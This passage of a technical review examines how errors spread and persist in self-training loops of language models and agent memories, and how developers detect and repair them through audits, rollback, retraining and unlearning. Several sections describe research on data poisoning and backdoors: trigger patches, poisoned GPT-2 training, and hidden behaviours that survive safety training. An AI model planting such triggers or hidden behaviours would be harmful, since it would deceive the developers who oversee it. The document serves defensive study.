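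Shao and colleagues tried this on the weights of a self-trained 7-billion-parameter model. They ran DPO on 1,000 preference pairs about safety, which raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. A thousand pairs is a small dataset, so a light correction was not enough, but we can infer little from it about what a larger one could do. Gong and colleagues also cite work in which researchers deliberately trained hidden behaviours into a model, and those behaviours survived later safety training.

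The most direct test for memory is in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In its benchmark, EvoPathBench, agents trade in a simulated market. Their weights stay fixed, but they can update stored memories or skill documents. In one part of the test, an agent has three episodes to learn a rule about the market. The rule then changes, and the agent has two more episodes to notice the change.

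No method reliably replaced the outdated rule. Some had higher average scores after the change, but none of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two episodes are little evidence, and trading results are noisy, so this doesn't prove that the agents kept the old rule. The method with the highest average after two updates was a memory that draws rules from single episodes. It also did worse on new tasks than an agent without memory, perhaps because a memory that changes its rules so readily also picks up bad ones.

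Lin and colleagues then compared two ways of accepting updates to the skill documents. The open version had no safeguards, while the other accepted an update only if tests showed improvement and no damage to earlier abilities.

| | Open | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Agreement between the tests and results on new tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

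The safeguards halved the harmful updates, but the last row shows that they did not improve predictions of which updates would help. The reduction came mostly from accepting fewer updates. In a related comparison, the share of updates that the agent saved fell by 61 percentage points.

Correcting a wrong rule requires an update to the memory, so a strict test that keeps out new errors can also keep out the correction to an old one. A developer can reduce this problem by treating corrections differently from other updates, for example by letting people overrule the test when they have evidence that a stored rule is wrong.

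### Is a repeated error easier to find?

Repetition makes an error easier to detect if the developer has a reference answer. One test question about a 10-gallon tank will expose the error almost every time, whereas an error that appears in 1% of answers could easily go undetected in a small test. Repetition also made the goblins noticeable, although each one was harmless.

Without a reference answer, an error can go unnoticed because the model repeats it. A common check for mistakes is to sample several answers and see whether they disagree. If the model says 45.5 litres every time, this check finds nothing wrong. Tan and colleagues scored error detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a detector based on disagreement scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer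 was true scored 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones.

A different model is more useful for finding these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A detector trained on the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer, using questions from another dataset, scored 0.73 on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors in science. Adding a second model's internal activity raised the score to 0.83. These models had not gone through a closed loop. If the second model had trained on the first one's outputs, it might have learned the same errors and been less help in finding them.

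## Finding and removing errors after training

A wrong example gets into the training data because the filter missed it, so running the same filter again is unlikely to find it. Rajput and colleagues saw this when their judge's estimate of the error rate stayed far below the rate measured against references. A useful check has to rely on something else, such as reference answers, tests the filter did not use, human reviewers, or at least a model that has not trained on the same data.

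### Auditing the accepted examples

The simplest check is to draw a random sample of the accepted examples and have people review them without seeing the filter's scores. If a share p of the accepted examples is wrong, the chance that n random examples contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the developer therefore needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p. If 2% of the examples are wrong, she needs 149. If 0.1% are wrong, she needs 2,995. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half of them, 149 becomes 299.

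Even if a sample of 149 examples contains no errors, as many as 2% of the rest could plausibly be wrong, or about 200 in a dataset of 10,000. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including an error when 2% of the data is wrong. Sampling separately from the groups most at risk takes fewer examples. If a third of the accepted answers to hard prompts are wrong, a sample of eight of them has about the same chance of including an error.

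An audit also removes few errors. If 200 of 10,000 examples are wrong, a random sample of 149 will contain about three of them. Finding 80% of the errors by reading at random would mean reading about 80% of the dataset. The developer usually has to start the repair with a few bad examples and a guess about what they have in common.

### When the filter itself breaks

Filters can also fail because of ordinary programming mistakes. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes one such failure in a system that detects fake medical images. With its weights frozen, the detector goes through 20 rounds. In each round, it reviews its errors on 40 labelled images, then writes lessons and small image-analysis programs for later use. An acceptance test compares the detector's answers with and without each proposed change. A change passes only if it doesn't lower the number of correct answers on the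 40 images and lowers it by at most one on 100 others.

In one batch of runs, the function that counted correct answers had two variables swapped, a five-character mistake. It looked for the true label in the detector's output and for the detector's answer in the image record, found neither, and counted the two missing values as a match. Every answer therefore counted as correct, with or without the proposed change. For a day, every comparison ended in a tie and every proposal passed. The main scoreboard used different code and worked normally, so it did not reveal the fault. Chen and Feng noticed it when a decision log showed 100% accuracy even though the detector had apparently recognised none of the real images and none of the fakes.

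They estimate that the broken test lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, because one configuration finished at 69.5% with the broken test and 87.0% with a working one. This estimate is probably too high. When they repeated the working configuration with other training images, it scored 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs average 79.3%, only 9.8 points above the faulty run.

Their remedy is a health check on the acceptance test. Without the proposed change, the detector must reproduce at least 70% of the answers already known to be correct in that round. This may not have caught the original bug, because the health check would have reported 100% if it used the same faulty function. When the check fails, the loop ignores the acceptance test and admits any change that runs without errors, then removes changes that perform poorly. It would be safer to admit nothing until someone has repaired the test.

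A more direct safeguard would be to submit a known harmful change in every round and stop the loop if it passes. For a data filter, the equivalent is to mix some known wrong answers into each batch, which also gives a running estimate of β. This is a recommendation that Chen and Feng did not test.

Their second safeguard addresses changes that pass individually but cause harm together. In one run, the loop accepted seven such changes in a single round, and the detector then labelled far too many images as real. Its overall accuracy of 83% looked acceptable, but it classified 94% of real images correctly and only 72% of fakes. A new check rejects the whole batch if accuracy on either type of image changes sharply, and it made no false rejections in 40 rounds. The same idea could apply to training data, since individually acceptable examples can also shift a model's behaviour when it trains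 on all of them.

### Returning to an earlier version

Once the developer knows about an error, the simplest repair is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before the model learned it. This removes the error along with everything else the model has learned since. The developer must know roughly when the model learned the error and have kept a checkpoint from before then. If the model already had the error when the loop began, no checkpoint from the loop will help.

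Restoring the model's earlier weights is not enough. If the bad examples stay in the data pool, the next round will train on them again. A wrong lesson left in the agent's memory, or a judge that has learned the error, can also bring the error back.

Removing errors can also remove useful learning. Chen and Feng tried automatically rolling back the detector's lessons and programs whenever accuracy fell by more than 3 points. The final score was 82.5% with rollback and 87.0% without it, and they conclude that rollback discarded useful lessons. But the 87.0% is the same result that did not repeat, and that configuration's three-run average is below 82.5%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether rollback helped or hurt.

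A run with a cap on the number of accepted changes did much worse, finishing at 63.0%. A harmful lesson entered in the first round, and the cap then blocked the changes that could have corrected it. This was a single run, but the safeguards in EvoPathBench also kept out useful updates along with harmful ones.

### Deleting the bad examples and retraining

A developer can keep more of what the model has learned by deleting only the bad examples and retraining from a clean starting point. This is the most reliable repair if she finds all of them, though it takes a lot of compute for a large model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to remove the effects of bad data from a trained model when only some of that data has been identified, a task it calls "corrective unlearning."

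Researchers trained image classifiers on data with two kinds of damage. In the first, they added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and gave them all the same label. The classifier learned to assign that label to any image with the patch. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs.

With the white patch, deleting the identified images and retraining did not help when the researchers had identified less than 80% of the patched images. In CIFAR-10, 1% of the 50,000 training images is 500, so about a hundred leftover patched images were enough for the model to keep the false rule. With the swapped labels, retraining helped steadily more as the share of identified images rose.

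*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work by saying that existing methods "degrade rapidly" below 80%. That fairly describes the patch experiment, but 80% is not a general threshold because the result depends on the kind of error.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain the difference by how much the bad examples resemble each other. If they all follow the same rule, the model can relearn it from a few examples that deletion missed and apply it to new cases. If each example is wrong in its own way, a missed one mostly affects the answer to that example. By this reasoning, errors from a false conversion rule should be harder to remove by deletion than the same number of unrelated arithmetic slips.

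### Counterexamples and edits

The developer can train the model on correct answers to the questions it gets wrong, instead of removing the cause. For the gallon error, she would need examples about fuel consumption, recipes and tanks of different sizes. She would also need British examples, or the model might learn to use the US gallon for everyone.

This requires her to know the correct answers and guess how far the error has spread. A narrow set of counterexamples can fix the answer to the test question but leave related errors in place, much as the lookalike scenarios did for Kutasov and colleagues.

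Fact editing is more targeted, changing selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, for example that a US gallon is 3.785 litres. The developer needs to know the correct fact, as Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RESTOR*. Fact editing suits errors that can be stated in a sentence, but not a general habit such as approving too many answers. Even for the gallon, an edit might correct the stated conversion and leave the answer of 45.5 litres unchanged, since a model can learn an answer without connecting it to the rule behind it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that knowledge in a model is entangled, so the side effects of removing one piece are hard to predict.

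### Unlearning a false fact

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. The most basic one, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the bad examples less probable. It does not train the model on what to write instead.

Rezaei and colleagues tested whether a model recovers correct knowledge when it unlearns false facts. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They trained a language model on the passages, then tried to make it unlearn them. Gradient ascent removed the false facts but mostly failed to restore the true ones. Negative preference optimization (NPO) restored the true facts in most cases, without using the correct answers.

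NPO resembles DPO with only the worse answer. As before, let r(y) be the change in an answer's log-probability since this stage of training began. The loss on a bad example is

NPO loss = −(2/λ) · log σ( −λ · r(y) )

and its slope with respect to r(y) is 2σ(λ · r(y)), which shows how strongly training pushes the answer down. At the start, r(y) is zero and the slope is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. With λ = 0.1, once the log-probability has fallen by 30, the slope is only 0.09. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, which can damage the rest of the model, while NPO nearly stops. This may be why more of the original knowledge survives.

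The false facts did more damage when the passages also contained correct statements about unrelated subjects. In those cases, unlearning worked better when the researchers isolated the false facts from the surrounding text. Revisions often contain one mistake in an otherwise good answer, so a developer should probably target the sentence with the wrong conversion rather than the whole answer. Unlearning also restored facts better when the model had been confident about them before. If the model never knew the size of a US gallon, unlearning the wrong figure can't supply the right one.

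### When every bad example is known

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave unlearning methods an easier task than Goel and colleagues did, because they supplied a full list of the bad data. The researchers poisoned, or deliberately corrupted, between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, which learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then tested eight unlearning methods, using up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

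No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining without the poisoned data. Some poisons lowered the image classifier's general accuracy, in one case to 81.7%. Further training on the clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But the same method usually failed against poisons that caused mistakes only on chosen targets, even though overall accuracy was good. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that results differ widely between attacks and settings when all the poisoned data is known.

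Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why further training failed to undo the effect of poisoned examples. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more training than the budget allowed. They also move the weights in a different direction. If they change the weights by d, an update g on clean data can undo that change only if g points partly in the direction of −d. In simple linear models, the two directions were almost at right angles. More training on good general data may therefore do little to correct a specific error, which supports using examples aimed at that error.

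Checking that the repair worked is also difficult. Most methods did well on a standard test for forgetting, which measures whether the deleted examples are still unusually predictable to the model. The researchers then used a more sensitive test, based on random noise they had hidden in some training images, and found traces after every method.

These were older, small models, and an attacker planted the poisoned examples, while errors in a closed loop are mostly accidental. The difference between planted and accidental errors may be smaller than it looks. An attacker designs examples to escape notice, and a filter similarly lets through only the errors it fails to detect.

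### Repairs that need only a few examples

Selective synaptic dampening, an older method, reduces the weights that matter much more for the bad examples than for the rest of the data. In tests by Goel and colleagues, it removed the white-patch rule with only 10% of the bad images identified, but it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by almost 9 points. It had no effect on the confusion between classes caused by swapped labels. The patch rule seemed to depend on a few unusually important weights, while the confusion was spread over many. Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined the method for poisoned data in *Potion* and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

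Work from 2025 and 2026 handles a wider range of errors. REM, the method of Schoepf and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the model.
2. Use NPO on the identified bad examples to push the error out of the original neurons.
3. Train on all the data again to recover lost accuracy, sending the identified bad examples through one fixed group of the new neurons. Bad examples that nobody has identified tend to be absorbed there as well.
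4. Remove the new neurons.

The researchers damaged 1,000 training images in three ways and varied the share of those images that were identified, from 10% to 100%. The table gives the average accuracy over all these cases.

| Repair | Damaged images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Delete the identified images and retrain | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 |
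| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Retraining scores poorly here because in most of the cases some bad images remained in the data.

Newatia and colleagues use a record from the original training. Their method, RELOAD, saves the sum of the gradients over the whole dataset at the end of training. A gradient shows how the loss changes with each weight, and gradients of separate examples add up, so

gradient of the deleted data = saved gradient − gradient of the remaining data

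The method takes one step to undo the deleted data's influence, resets the weights most closely tied to that data, and trains on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, it restored high accuracy even when only ten of the images were known to be poisoned, but a slower method did better on CIFAR-100.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need none of the original data. They create new examples of the suspected error and briefly train the damaged model on them, which makes the error worse. The change in the weights shows roughly which direction the error lies in, and they then move the opposite way:

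repaired weights = θ − s · (θ_worse − θ)

where θ_worse are the weights after the extra training and s sets the size of the correction. For a backdoor, they choose the smallest s that leaves the trigger working on no more than 1% of their new examples. This nearly eliminated backdoors in image classifiers and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

For the gallon error, a developer could write new American questions with British conversions, train on them briefly and subtract the resulting change. She would need to know the kind of error but not which training examples contain it, which would be a great advantage in a closed loop. But the results on correcting errors for all three methods come from image classifiers. Newatia and colleagues tested language models only on forgetting fictional authors. Their method worked when the model had to forget 1% of the authors, but at 5%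 and 10% it failed to restore the model's general performance.

### Why a closed loop makes bad examples harder to identify

Most of these experiments used a fixed set of bad examples, but in a closed loop, a model that has learned an error writes new examples of it. Suppose the wrong answer about the 10-gallon tank passes the filter in round 1. In round 2, the trained model might write that a 12-gallon tank holds 54.6 litres, and in round 3 it might use the same conversion factor to calculate a car's fuel consumption. A search for the original figures could miss both. The search also has to cover preference data, since OpenAI notes that a habit can spread through it as well as through fine-tuning text.

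These descendants also reduce the share of bad data that the developer has identified. Suppose round 1 contains 100 examples of the error and later rounds add 60 more. If she finds all of the original 100, she has found only 62.5% of the total. Whenever the number of descendants is more than a quarter of the number of originals, even a complete list of the originals covers less than 80% of the bad data.

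*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. "Untraining" removes the influence of the training examples listed for removal. "Unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, also removes the behaviour that those examples represent, which is what the developer of a closed loop needs. A method can untrain the listed examples completely and leave the behaviour intact, because the model still learns it from similar examples that nobody listed.

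All 160 examples support the same false rule, so they resemble the white patch more than random label errors, and leaving a few in the data might be enough for the model to relearn the rule. That comparison could be too pessimistic, because the patch always came with the same label and nothing in the data contradicted the false rule, while a language model has probably seen the correct size of a US gallon many times in its original training. None of the repair experiments measured how quickly a false rule returns in a loop of language models.

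Relearning is a known weakness of unlearning. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. The next round of a closed loop could supply such examples. A sensible test is to run one more round after the repair, then ask the model the original question, reworded versions of it, questions that depend on the same rule, and British questions where 4.546 is correct.

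### Records that make repair possible

If a developer knows which model wrote each example, she can remove an error's descendants without searching for each one. She can discard everything written by versions trained after the error entered the training data, return to the last clean version and generate new data with a corrected filter. This removes the descendants however they are worded, but it also discards many good examples. She still has to find the original errors in the round where they began.

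This is possible only if the developer has stored certain information with each item:

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Version of the model that wrote the item | Discarding everything that an affected model wrote |
| Full prompt, including any hints or instructions removed before training | Finding out what the generator could see that the trained model can't |
| Reflection, even if it is not used for training | Finding the false rule behind a wrong answer |
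| Filter decision, score and filter version | Rechecking everything that a faulty filter accepted |
| Parent examples, such as the first answer or the attempts behind a lesson | Following an error to the items based on it |

For the gallon error, the reflection would be the most useful record, because it states the false rule in plain words.

Measurements support only part of this. The MemDoctor experiment showed the value of knowing the source of an error in memory. The saved gradient in RELOAD helped repair image classifiers. The decision log in *MedForge-RSI* exposed a broken filter, but this was a single incident, not a comparison with a system that kept no log. Keeping all five records for training data is a recommendation based on how the repairs work. No experiment here has measured how much faster or more complete a repair becomes with them.

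Parent links can connect a revision to its first answer, or a lesson to the attempts that produced it. They can't show which training examples led a model to write a new answer, because the weights combine the effects of all the training examples. When an error spreads through the weights, only the model version, of these records, connects an example to the data behind it, and it identifies only a whole dataset, not individual examples.
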